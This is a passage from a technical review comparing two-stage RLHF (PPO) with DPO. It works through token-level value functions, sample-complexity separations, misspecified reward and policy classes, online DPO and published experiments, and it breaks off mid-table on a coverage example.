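$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} r^*(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response,}\\[4pt] \beta\log\sum_s \pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\big(q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last token's score is the reward of the finished response. An earlier token's score is a soft average of the scores of the tokens that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities under the reference policy. The reference policy therefore affects every score except the last, even though it has no effect on which response a labeler prefers.

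For example, suppose a response has two tokens, where the first is A or B and the second is C or D. The reward is 2 if the second token is C and 0 if it is D, so the first token doesn't matter to labelers. Let $\beta=1$. The reference policy picks A and B equally often, but it follows A with C 90% of the time and B with C only 10% of the time.

A reward model needs one weight for this, on whether the second token is C. For the policy, the recursion gives C a score of 2 and D a score of 0, and then

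$$q^*(A)=\log(0.9e^2+0.1)\approx 1.91, \qquad q^*(B)=\log(0.1e^2+0.9)\approx 0.49.$$

The optimal policy picks A 80% of the time, because A makes C more likely. It then picks C 98.5% of the time after A and 45% of the time after B. The implicit reward of each response is the sum of two parts, one from each token:

| Response | True reward | From the first token | From the second token | Implicit reward |
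|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 2 | +0.48 | +0.09 | 0.57 |
| B, C | 2 | −0.94 | +1.51 | 0.57 |
| A, D | 0 | +0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| B, D | 0 | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

The totals match the true reward up to a constant, because normalizing the second token's probabilities to sum to 1 cancels the first token's score. But the policy gets the totals right only if it has learned the preference for A.

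Suppose the policy adjusted only the second token and left A and B at 50% each. Its implicit rewards would be the second-token column alone. It would still rank every response ending in C above every response ending in D, but it would imply that labelers prefer the response B, C to the response A, C 80% of the time, when they are indifferent. It would write C 72% of the time, compared with 88% for the optimal policy. So a policy can correctly rank every pair of responses whose rewards differ and still be well short of the optimum.

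If the reward is a sum of contributions from each token, $q^*$ is the current token's contribution plus a soft value function $v^*$, which accounts for all later tokens. Shi and colleagues call the need to learn $v^*$ the "curse of value function". A simple reward can have a complicated $v^*$, because $v^*$ depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

### A sparse reward with a dense value function

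To turn this into a theorem, Shi and colleagues construct a task with no prompt and two output tokens, $a$ and $b$. The first token has $d$ features $\psi(a)$, and the pair has $d$ features $\psi(a,b)$. The true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, w_s^\top\psi(a) + \beta\,\psi_1(a,b),$$

where $\psi_1$ is the first of the $d$ features and $w_s$ is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero. They then choose the pair features so that $\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+w_d^\top\psi(a)$, where $w_d$ is a dense vector, and they let the reference policy choose the second token without regard to the first. The soft value of writing $a$ first is then $\beta\, w_d^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant.

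For the first token, the reward model therefore has to learn $w_s$, which has $k$ nonzero entries, while the policy has to learn $w_s+w_d$, which can have up to $d$ nonzero entries. In the comparisons, the second token always repeats the first, and both learners are given the correct second-token weights, so they only have to estimate the first-token weights.

The error is the average squared mistake in predicting the reward difference between the two responses in each training pair. The proofs rely on results from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025), which shows that sparsity lowers the best achievable error rate from $d/n$ to $(k/n)\log(d/k)$.

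| Learner | Estimator | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Best fit with at most $k$ nonzero weights | at most $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model | Maximum likelihood with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO | Maximum likelihood | at most $d/n$ |
| DPO | Any estimator | at least $d/n$, once $n$ is of order $d^2\log d$ |

The reward model's advantage requires both a sparse target and an estimator that exploits sparsity. If the reward model uses plain maximum likelihood instead, both methods fit a weight vector with no sparsity constraint to the same feature differences, under the same cap on its length. They therefore make identical predictions, with error of order $d/n$.

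The lower bound for "any estimator" applies only to procedures that, like DPO, must learn $w_d$ from the comparisons. Someone who knows the features and the reference policy can compute $w_d$ without any labels. The second stage of RLHF uses this information to turn the sparse reward model into a policy from the same class that DPO searches, with an implicit reward as accurate as the reward model.

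Either method can have the simpler target, depending on how the features relate to the reward. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policy always faces a more complex target than the reward model, but changing the reward in their own construction gives a counterexample. The features and the reference policy stay the same, but the true reward becomes $\beta w_s^\top\psi(a)+\beta\psi_1(b)$, so that each token contributes through a few features of its own. The policy's first-token weights are then the sparse vector $w_s$, while the reward model, with its weight on $\psi_1(a,b)$ still fixed at 1, has to learn the dense vector $w_s-w_d$.

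They expect the reward to be simpler because people often judge by a few factors, as when someone chooses a phone by its price and a handful of other features. This is plausible for phones, but for a language model those few factors must also correspond to a few of the network's features, which the theorem assumes.

### From reward error to policy value

A more accurate reward should produce a better policy, and Shi and colleagues also bound the regularized suboptimality gap. For two-stage RLHF, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}\cdot\sqrt d$ with the best $k$-feature fit and $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}\cdot\sqrt d$ with the $\ell_1$ penalty. For DPO, it is at most of order $d/\sqrt n$ and, in the worst case, at least of order $d^2/n$. Converting error on the labeled pairs into error on the responses the policies generate adds the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ to the upper bounds.

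With the best $k$-feature fit, RLHF's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound when $n$ is less than roughly $d^3/(k\log d)$. That lower bound holds only when $n$ is greater than roughly $d^2\log d$. Ignoring constants, both conditions can hold only if $k\log^2 d < d$.

With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the bounds don't prove a separation at any sample size. RLHF's bound is the smaller one only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)^{1/3}$, which is less than the $d^2\log d$ that the lower bound requires. The same problem affects the reward errors in the table above. The separation is therefore proven only for the best $k$-feature fit, which in general requires a search over subsets of the features and is impractical when there are thousands of features. Yao and colleagues prove a nearly optimal rate for the $\ell_1$ estimator under further assumptions about the data. If the two-token task met those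 assumptions, the separation in reward error would extend to that estimator.

DPO's lower bound also relies on an unusually harsh worst case. In the proof, the vocabulary depends on the error DPO has already made, with half the added tokens placed exactly where DPO overrates them and half where it underrates them. A fixed vocabulary would rarely match the error so closely.

### The theorem at benchmark scale

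The 13-billion-parameter model that Ivison and colleagues trained has 5,120 numbers in its last hidden layer, which is a natural value for $d$ if only the final layer matters. For $k$, Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that an effective reward model built on frozen features can use as few as 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights, which would be 215 to 384 features here.

With these numbers, $d/(k\log d)$ is between 1.6 and 2.8. Under the sharper rate of Yao and colleagues, which has $\log(d/k)$ in place of $\log d$, the ratio is between 5.1 and 7.5. So, ignoring constants, DPO might need 1.6 to 7.5 times as many comparisons to reach the same reward error. A factor of 5 would matter to anyone paying for labels. But these ratios compare a sparse estimator with an ordinary one, and developers normally train reward models with the ordinary logistic loss. Weight decay, if they use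 it, shrinks all the weights without setting most of them to zero.

The lower bound's condition on $n$ is much harder to meet. It requires at least $d^2$, or 26 million comparisons, and about 224 million with the logarithm included. Ivison and colleagues used at most 60,908 per dataset, and all of HH-RLHF has about 170,000. RLHF's upper bound drops below DPO's lower bound only when $n$ is under 41 to 73 million, but the lower bound applies only from about 224 million. With constants set to 1, there is therefore no sample size at which the theorem guarantees that RLHF wins.

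The upper bounds aren't informative at this scale either. At 60,908 comparisons and $k=215$, they are about 12 for RLHF and 21 for DPO, again with constants set to 1. The theorem assumes features and weights of bounded length, so a gap that large would exceed the range of the reward.

If preferences effectively depended on 100 directions in the network's features, $d^2\log d$ would be about 46,000, and the larger benchmark datasets have more comparisons than that. But none of the benchmark studies estimates an effective dimension, and it could be larger because training usually updates all the layers.

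### Measuring the implicit reward

Researchers can test the theorem's main prediction directly, whether or not the theorem applies. The prediction is that a reward model and a DPO policy trained on the same pairs should differ in how well they rank new pairs, especially when labels are scarce.

Shi and colleagues ran this test on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset Xu and colleagues used for their safety comparisons. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, then used it as the starting point for an ordinary DPO policy and an ordinary reward model, both trained on the same preference pairs. They used subsets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and three random seeds for each run, and trained separately on labels for which response was safer and which was better overall. As they reduced the number of pairs, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

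This agrees with the theorem about which method leads and when the lead matters, but it is weak evidence for the cause. The reward model won without a sparse estimator, although in the two-token task a reward model has no advantage without one. Shi and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively and used the same learning rate for both methods, which may suit one better than the other. For the largest set of safety labels, they trained the reward model for twice as many passes over the data to raise its training accuracy.

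*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the larger measurement. It compares an explicit reward model, which has a linear output layer, with the implicit reward that DPO trains, using the same starting model, training pairs and loss for both. The experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds, and trained on either UltraFeedback (general chat) or RewardMATH (mathematics). The table shows how often each type gave the preferred response the higher reward, where guessing would score 50%.

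| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
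| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On new UltraFeedback pairs, the implicit reward was 10.6 points less accurate. Shi and colleagues cite these results in support of their argument, and the UltraFeedback result does support it. The other results are harder to reconcile with a general lack of statistical efficiency. After training on chat, the implicit reward was 9.9 points more accurate on mathematics and code, and two models that tied on held-out RewardMATH pairs were 47 points apart on mathematics from another source.

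### An explanation from wording

Razin and colleagues attribute this pattern to how each type of reward changes during training. They assume that the network's hidden representations stay fixed and only the output layer learns. Write $h_{x,y}$ for the representation of a prompt and response. One small training step on a pair $(x,y^+,y^-)$ changes the explicit reward of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

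$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

The new response gains if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. These representations capture much of the meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner should gain too.

For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term contains a similar inner product, but multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. If $u$ is the new token, $v$ the training token, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's next-token distributions at those two positions, the coefficient is

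$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[u=v] - p'(u) - p(v) + \sum_s p(s)\,p'(s).$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "sure" 40% and a third word 20% at both positions. If the winner used "yes", the coefficient is $1-0.4-0.4+0.36=0.56$ for a new response that also uses "yes" and $-0.44$ for one that uses "sure". Training thus lowers the reward of the response with "sure", even though it means the same thing, because raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of "sure".

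In the simplest case, where every response is one token, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward learns nothing about tokens missing from the training data. The normalization cancels because both responses in a pair share it, so training on a pair changes the output weights of only its two tokens. Any two unseen tokens stay tied, so accuracy on them is exactly 50%. The explicit reward, trained on the same pairs, can rank unseen tokens correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

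They also tested longer responses and trained all layers. They wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both types of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's fell to about 2%. This is much worse than guessing, as expected from the negative coefficients.

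Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ while its policy becomes at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely to write a correct one. If correct answers were extremely unlikely at the start, they can remain so. This result weakens a common alternative explanation, that DPO struggles because its model must learn to produce good responses, which is often harder than recognizing them.

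An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the policy's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the policy wrote no correct routes.

The puzzle also bears on the value-function argument. Its $q^*$ should be very hard to learn, because scoring the first few points of a route requires knowing whether anyone can complete it. The implicit reward still came out slightly ahead, which suggests that this difficulty does not determine how well a policy learns to rank. A policy can rank by adjusting some tokens and not others, as in the example with A, B, C and D. The value function matters for matching the true size of reward differences and for writing good responses, but ranking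 accuracy measures neither.

Razin and colleagues fairly object that the separation result of Shi and colleagues requires unusual reward parameterizations and an estimator tailored to one particular reward. Their own theorem also has strong assumptions, but it gives each token its own output weights, as language models do. The policy in the two-token task instead shares one weight vector across all tokens. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, using every token's representation in the explicit reward, which is closer to the reward model in the two-token task, did not account for the gap.

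If the implicit reward is worse because it has more to estimate, its disadvantage should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If it is worse because it depends on wording, more comparisons help only as far as they add new wording. Shi and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, and Razin and colleagues varied the wording. An experiment that varied both would help show how much each cause contributes.

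Either cause could help explain why PPO beats DPO when both learn from the same labels, but a weaker implicit reward doesn't translate directly into a lower benchmark score. On UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was 10.6 points less accurate in Razin and colleagues' experiments, while PPO led DPO by only 1.2 points in Ivison and colleagues' benchmark averages. The models and units differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but Ivison and colleagues also got no better policy from their more accurate reward model.

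## Gaps that remain with unlimited data

A gap between two methods can persist however many comparisons they train on, because one of the models may be unable to represent the right answer. Theorists call a model class realizable if it contains the truth and mis-specified if it does not. The best fit within a mis-specified class depends on what the training loss measures, and DPO's loss measures something different from the loss in the second stage of RLHF.

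Shi and colleagues isolate this effect by assuming exact optimization and unlimited comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. The results then depend on whether the reward class contains the true reward $r^*$ and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They expect the policy class to lack $\pi^*$ more often than the reward class lacks $r^*$, since a policy also has to represent the value of unfinished responses.

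### An example with three responses

A small example from their proofs, with numbers filled in, shows how each kind of weakness works. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A and B with a true reward of 1 and C with a true reward of 0. The reference policy picks each a third of the time, and $\beta=0.1$. Labelers then prefer A to C and B to C 73% of the time, and are indifferent between A and B. The optimal policy picks A and B about half the time each and almost never picks C. Its regularized value, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, is 0.959.

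Now suppose that C's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B. A log-linear policy must then have the form

$$\pi(A)\propto e^{u},\qquad \pi(B)\propto e^{-u},\qquad \pi(C)\propto 1,$$

with a single number $u$ to learn. It can favor A over B, or B over A, but it cannot make C less likely than both.

The implicit rewards of this policy are $\beta u$, $-\beta u$ and 0 for A, B and C. Raising $u$ above zero improves the match to the labels on A against C but worsens the match on B against C, and the labels on A against B also favor $u=0$. The DPO loss is therefore lowest at $u=0$. DPO returns the reference policy, which writes the bad response a third of the time and has a value of 0.667.

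Two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model learns the rewards 1, 1 and 0. The second stage then maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, without requiring the policy to fit the comparisons. The best choice is $u\approx 10$ (or $-10$), where the policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time. The KL penalty is 0.110 and almost no reward is lost, so the value is 0.890. DPO does worse because its loss penalizes wrong predictions about B against C, even though a good policy in this class would hardly ever write either.

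RLHF has this advantage only if the reward difference exceeds $3\beta$, which is 0.3 here. With a smaller difference, the KL penalty outweighs the gain from moving away from the reference policy, and both methods return that policy.

A restricted reward model can also cause a gap. If the reward must be linear in the same features while the policy can be any distribution, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses. Because no response has a higher reward than another, RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO reaches the optimum. The table gives the values in this example next to the general results that Shi and colleagues prove.

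| Reward class | Policy class | General result | RLHF here | DPO here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Adequate | Too weak | RLHF at least as good | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO at least as good | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Too weak | Too weak, and equivalent to the reward class | Tie | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Too weak | Too weak in a different way | Either can win | | |

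When the reward class and the policy class are equivalent, PPO and DPO perform equally well even if both classes are misspecified, because reward fitting and DPO are still the same regression. The DPO policy is already the best policy for its implicit reward, so a second stage of policy optimization would not change it.

The example also shows that, even with unlimited data, what a mis-specified method learns depends on which pairs labelers compare. If labelers compared only A with C, DPO would find $u=10$ and match RLHF's 0.890. If they compared every pair equally often, it would stay at 0.667. With an adequate policy class, DPO would learn the same difference between A and C from either dataset. Shi and colleagues mention a concurrent paper on the same weakness, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026), and describe it as a geometric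 account of why DPO is not an ideal way to estimate a reward.

### Whether fresh comparisons rescue DPO

If the choice of pairs matters, DPO might do better by choosing them during training, as online DPO does. This is similar to the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues ran. In this analysis, the new labels follow the true preferences, so online DPO gets information that offline DPO lacks.

Shi and colleagues consider a sampling scheme called PILAF, which draws each pair with probability proportional to

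$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}{\sigma'\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is largest when the two implicit rewards are equal, so the scheme oversamples pairs that the policy considers lopsided. The reason is that the DPO gradient for a pair contains the error in the predicted win probability, which is roughly $\sigma'$ times the error in the predicted reward difference. Dividing by $\sigma'$ leaves the error in the reward difference, and averaging that error over the policy's own responses gives the gradient of the regularized value. Online DPO then approximates what RLHF does with the true reward.

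The approximation works only for modest rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and every implicit reward difference is within $\delta$ of the truth, the relative error for each pair is at most $\delta/\big(6\sqrt3\,\sigma'(R+\delta)\big)$. With $\delta=0.1$, this bound is about 5% for $R=1$ but about 170,000% for $R=12$, which is too large to be useful.

Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to help when the policy class is too weak. Their example uses the same three responses with $\beta=1$, rewards of 12, 12 and 0, and $u$ restricted to $[-2, 2]$. Online DPO with PILAF stays at the reference policy, with a value of 8.0, while RLHF reaches 9.9.

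This failure depends on $\beta$. Near $u=0$, online DPO returns to the reference policy only if $1.5\beta$ is larger than the margin by which labelers prefer A to C (the share who choose A minus the share who choose C). A margin can't exceed 1, so at $\beta=1$ online DPO always returns. In the version with $\beta=0.1$ and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the margin is 0.46 and $1.5\beta$ is 0.15. A slight tilt toward A then makes pairs of A and C more common than pairs of B and C, the tilt grows, and online DPO ends at $u\approx 10$ with the same value as RLHF. So the proof establishes that fresh comparisons can fail, but in this example they succeed when $\beta$ is closer to the values Ivison and colleagues used.

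Online DPO can also beat both RLHF and offline DPO. Shi and colleagues give the three responses rewards of 24, 12 and 0, keep $\beta=1$ and the limit on $u$, and set the reward class equal to the policy class. RLHF and offline DPO then both produce the best response 59% of the time. Online DPO produces it 87% of the time because its training pairs increasingly come from the responses the policy favors.

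### When both classes are too weak

For classes that are weak in different ways, Shi and colleagues prove only that either method can outperform the other, with one constructed example for each outcome. These examples are more unusual than the general statement suggests.

In one example where RLHF does better, the reward class contains a single function, which ranks A first, C second and B last. This ranking is wrong because B is as good as A, but it steers the policy toward A, and RLHF scores 0.729 against DPO's 0.667. DPO's implicit reward, which is the same for A, B and C, fits the comparisons better but yields a worse policy.

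In one example where DPO outperforms RLHF, the policy class contains only policies that strongly favor A over B. The reward class is larger and includes a function that gives A and B a reward of 2 instead of 1. RLHF learns this exaggerated reward and moves further from the reference policy than it should. Shi and colleagues present this as a case where a more expressive reward class makes RLHF overfit. The resulting loss in value is tiny, about five millionths.

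They also conclude from their analysis that, in general, better reward learning yields a higher expected value. The construction with the lucky reward is a counterexample if "better" means a closer fit to the comparisons, which is what reward models are trained for. The principle holds if "better" means more accurate on the responses that the resulting policy writes, which researchers rarely measure.

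### The constant term in the bounds

Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through upper bounds. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, when the true reward is outside the linear class, the bounds for RLHF and DPO each include an extra term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. For RLHF, this term is the distance between the true reward and the best reward in the class, and for DPO, it is the distance between the best regularized policy in the class and the ideal one.

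Such terms are a useful reminder that error can level off above zero, but they are a poor guide to which method does better. Shi and colleagues' versions bound DPO's gap by the largest error in any implicit reward difference, and RLHF's gap by the largest error in the reward model plus the largest mismatch between the learned reward and the policy's implicit reward. In the three-response example with a weak policy class and $\beta=0.1$, RLHF has the larger bound (2, against 1 for DPO) but the smaller actual gap (0.069, against 0.293).

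Increasing $n$ can test for a constant term. If mis-specification causes the difference between PPO and DPO, the difference should level off, whereas a purely statistical difference should keep shrinking.

### Experiments with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, the 774-million-parameter model from their data-efficiency experiment, with three random seeds. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They made the policy class weak by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and the reward class weak by training only the last layer block and a new output layer. For an adequate reward class, they gave RLHF the true reward.

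| Reward model | Policy | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | All layers trained | RLHF, by more as the rewards grew |
| True reward | First half frozen | RLHF |
| Mostly frozen | All layers trained | DPO |
| Mostly frozen | First half frozen | DPO |

These outcomes agree with the propositions, but the two DPO wins are weak evidence. DPO was trained online on exact preference probabilities, which Shi and colleagues computed from the true reward. In the runs with a weak reward model, RLHF had only a network trained on the dataset's own safety labels, about 9,000 pairs. DPO therefore had information about the measure of success that RLHF lacked, and it could have won for that reason even if the reward class had been large enough.

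The run with the true reward and a half-frozen policy is a fairer test because both methods used the true reward, but neither method was PPO. For stability, Shi and colleagues trained the RLHF policy by regression, reducing the squared difference between true and implicit reward gaps on pairs from the current policy. This loss has the same gradient as the regularized value, so it is a legitimate substitute for exact RLHF. The main difference between the two methods was then whether they used a squared or a logistic loss on the same kind of data. The result supports the mechanism in the three-response example but provides little evidence about PPO.

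In their first case, the theory predicts a tie because the two methods share an optimum when both classes are adequate, but RLHF pulled ahead as Shi and colleagues scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 1 to 4. They attribute this to the error in online DPO's approximation, which grows with the rewards. If so, the methods differ in how they reach the optimum, not in the optimum itself. A fully trained GPT-2 Large may also be too small to represent the optimal policy.

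### When judging is simpler than writing

The propositions do not explain why a reward model would be adequate when a policy built from the same network is not. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, approach this from a puzzle about information. A reward model contains no more information about human preferences than the comparisons that trained it, and sampling from the policy adds none. So the detour through a reward model can only lose information. They also prove that exact RLHF and exact DPO tie when the two classes are equivalent. (With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the optimum.)

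They then looked for a gap where this theorem predicts none. Using Reddit summaries and Pythia models, they trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same SFT model on the same human comparisons. The reward model's architecture differed from the policy's only by one added layer. To avoid comparing optimizers, they replaced PPO with a form of online DPO. The policy writes 25 summaries for each prompt, the fitted reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst, without any new human judgments.

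A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, reports how often GPT-4o preferred each method's summaries to human-written ones, with three seeds per method.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
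| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model beat ordinary DPO by about six points at both sizes, with the same loss and number of training steps, so a badly tuned PPO cannot be the cause. The result does not contradict the theorem, because a network with an added output layer does not have the same function class as a policy. Swamy and colleagues themselves found that explicit reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than implicit rewards, and that including the reference policy in the implicit reward, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further.

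One explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, as checking a completed Sudoku is simpler than solving it, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward model then tends to find a simple reward, so PPO's second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. The reward model adds no information about the labels, but the two-step procedure favors policies that are optimal for simple rewards, which helps if the true reward is simple.

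A version of this can be proved. For any subset of simple rewards, if the policy class contains the optimal policy for each, two-stage RLHF restricted to that subset gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly over the corresponding set of policies. The theorem doesn't establish that real reward models are simple; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

Swamy and colleagues varied model size by pairing SFT policies of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters with reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion. For each pair, they sampled up to 25 summaries from the policy, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and measured its win rate. A small reward model worked almost as well as a large one with the large policy, and a large reward model gave the small policy no visible advantage. A larger policy raised the win rate. This is decent evidence that a small network can judge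 summaries about as well as these data allow. It is weaker evidence that writing summaries requires a larger network, since a bigger pretrained model writes better ones before any preference training.

A stronger test is to find tasks where the explanation predicts no gap. Two-word summaries need little planning, so writing them should be nearly as simple as judging them. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 21.9% with DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. The other task used ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written summary appear in order in the model's summary. The reward model never saw the human summaries, so judging well would require inferring their text. Online DPO scored 0.352 and DPO 0.354, while a second pass of ordinary DPO scored 0.358.

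Both predictions came true, which is stronger evidence than agreement with gaps that Swamy and colleagues already knew about. The ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation, though. A reward that depends on hidden text is nearly impossible to learn from a limited number of comparisons, and optimizing a poor reward model would not help under any theory. The two-word result also fits the token-level account of Shi and colleagues, in which shorter responses leave less value for the policy to learn.

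Under Swamy and colleagues' explanation, unlike under mis-specification, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because DPO would have enough comparisons to identify the right policy without help from a simple reward. In the 2025 version of the paper, they trained both methods on increasing fractions of the dataset, and online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout.

A policy class that is too weak would produce a flat gap like this one. Swamy and colleagues argue that the result is also compatible with their account, because the reward model may become more complex as data accumulate, and precisely determining a summarization policy may take far more comparisons than exist. They may be right, but then the trend over the range they tested cannot rule out either explanation. The flat gap also fits poorly with any theory in which the lead shrinks like $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt n$.

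### The published results said to confirm the theory

Shi and colleagues list six published results that they say support their analysis. The table covers whether either of two ordinary causes, a poorly tuned PPO or unequal information, would also explain each result.

| Published result | What it supports, in their view | Poorly tuned PPO? | Unequal information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rewards predict comparisons better than implicit ones (Razin and colleagues) | DPO needs more data | No, PPO plays no part | No |
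| Larger policies help, larger reward models do not (Swamy and colleagues) | Policies need more capacity | No, PPO plays no part | No, but larger models have better pretraining |
| Online DPO does not improve on DPO with ROUGE-L (Swamy and colleagues) | Online DPO cannot fix a weak policy class | No, PPO plays no part | No |
| PPO beats DPO on SafeRLHF and APPS (Xu and colleagues) | RLHF wins if only the policy class is weak | No, PPO won | Yes on APPS |
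| PPO beats DPO with a good reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | The same, or both classes are weak | No, PPO won | Partly, since PPO added its own responses |
| DPO beats PPO on film reviews (Rafailov and colleagues) | DPO wins if the reward class is weak, or both are | Yes | No, PPO with the true reward also lost |

The ROUGE-L result does not fit the claim that Shi and colleagues make about it. The experiment made the reward harder to learn without changing the policy. With human labels, online DPO improved the same 1.4-billion-parameter model by almost ten points, which should not have happened if the model's policy class were too weak for online DPO to help.

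To explain the results of Xu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues assume that PPO had a perfect reward. This was true on APPS, where the tests were the reward, but on SafeRLHF PPO had to learn its reward from the comparisons. The proposition about weak policies also applies only if the policy class was weak, and the study provides no evidence that it was. A weak class would not explain why iterative DPO ended below its starting model on APPS, since the class contained that model.

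On film reviews, DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward, so PPO's failure to reach its optimum can explain the result even if the reward class is not weak.

Shi and colleagues use the case in which the policy class and the reward class are both weak to explain both Ivison and colleagues' result, where PPO won, and Rafailov and colleagues' result, where DPO won. Either method may win in that case, so neither result could have contradicted the explanation. The other cases are almost as easy to fit after the fact, since researchers can attribute a PPO win to a weak policy class, a DPO win to a weak reward class, and a tie to two adequate classes or two equivalent ones. The theory becomes testable only if researchers measure the weakness separately, for example by enlarging one model while holding the labels fixed and checking whether the gap changes as predicted.

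### What better reward models did for PPO

Ivison and colleagues come close to such a test because they trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO against several reward models. If PPO's advantage over DPO depends on reward quality, a better reward model should increase it.

Replacing their standard 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 53.0% to 58.0%. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. This overall gain may be noise, since two of their PPO runs with the same setup differed by about half a point. The GSM gain is large enough to take seriously, but it does not show that the smaller model class was mis-specified. A larger model may learn more about mathematics from the same limited labels, or bring more of it from pretraining.

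A reward model with better ranking ability did not increase PPO's lead over DPO. On UltraFeedback, the lead fell from 1.2 points to about 0.6 with the 13-billion-parameter reward model, which scored far higher on RewardBench.

Both results count against the explanation that PPO beat DPO by about a point because of the quality of its reward model, as researchers usually measure it. Neither result refutes the propositions, which concern expected reward under the labelers' preferences. RewardBench tests rankings of other models' responses, and a reward model can do well there while making mistakes on the responses produced during PPO training.

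## Coverage of the preference data

Labelers judge a limited set of responses, and preference training may move the policy toward quite different ones. When coverage is poor, meaning that the labeled responses do not represent those the policy writes, a reward can fit every labeled pair and still be badly wrong about the trained policy's output. Both PPO and DPO face this problem. But PPO samples from its policy during training, so its KL penalty acts on responses the policy produces, while DPO compares the policy with the reference only on labeled responses. Some theorists argue that this gives PPO a statistical advantage.

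### A reward that stays wrong however many labels arrive

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze a linear reward fitted by maximum likelihood. Their greedy policy always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, without a KL penalty. They construct a case with no prompt, four responses and three features in which this policy keeps failing as the number of comparisons grows.

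| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ against A, one against C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one against B |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

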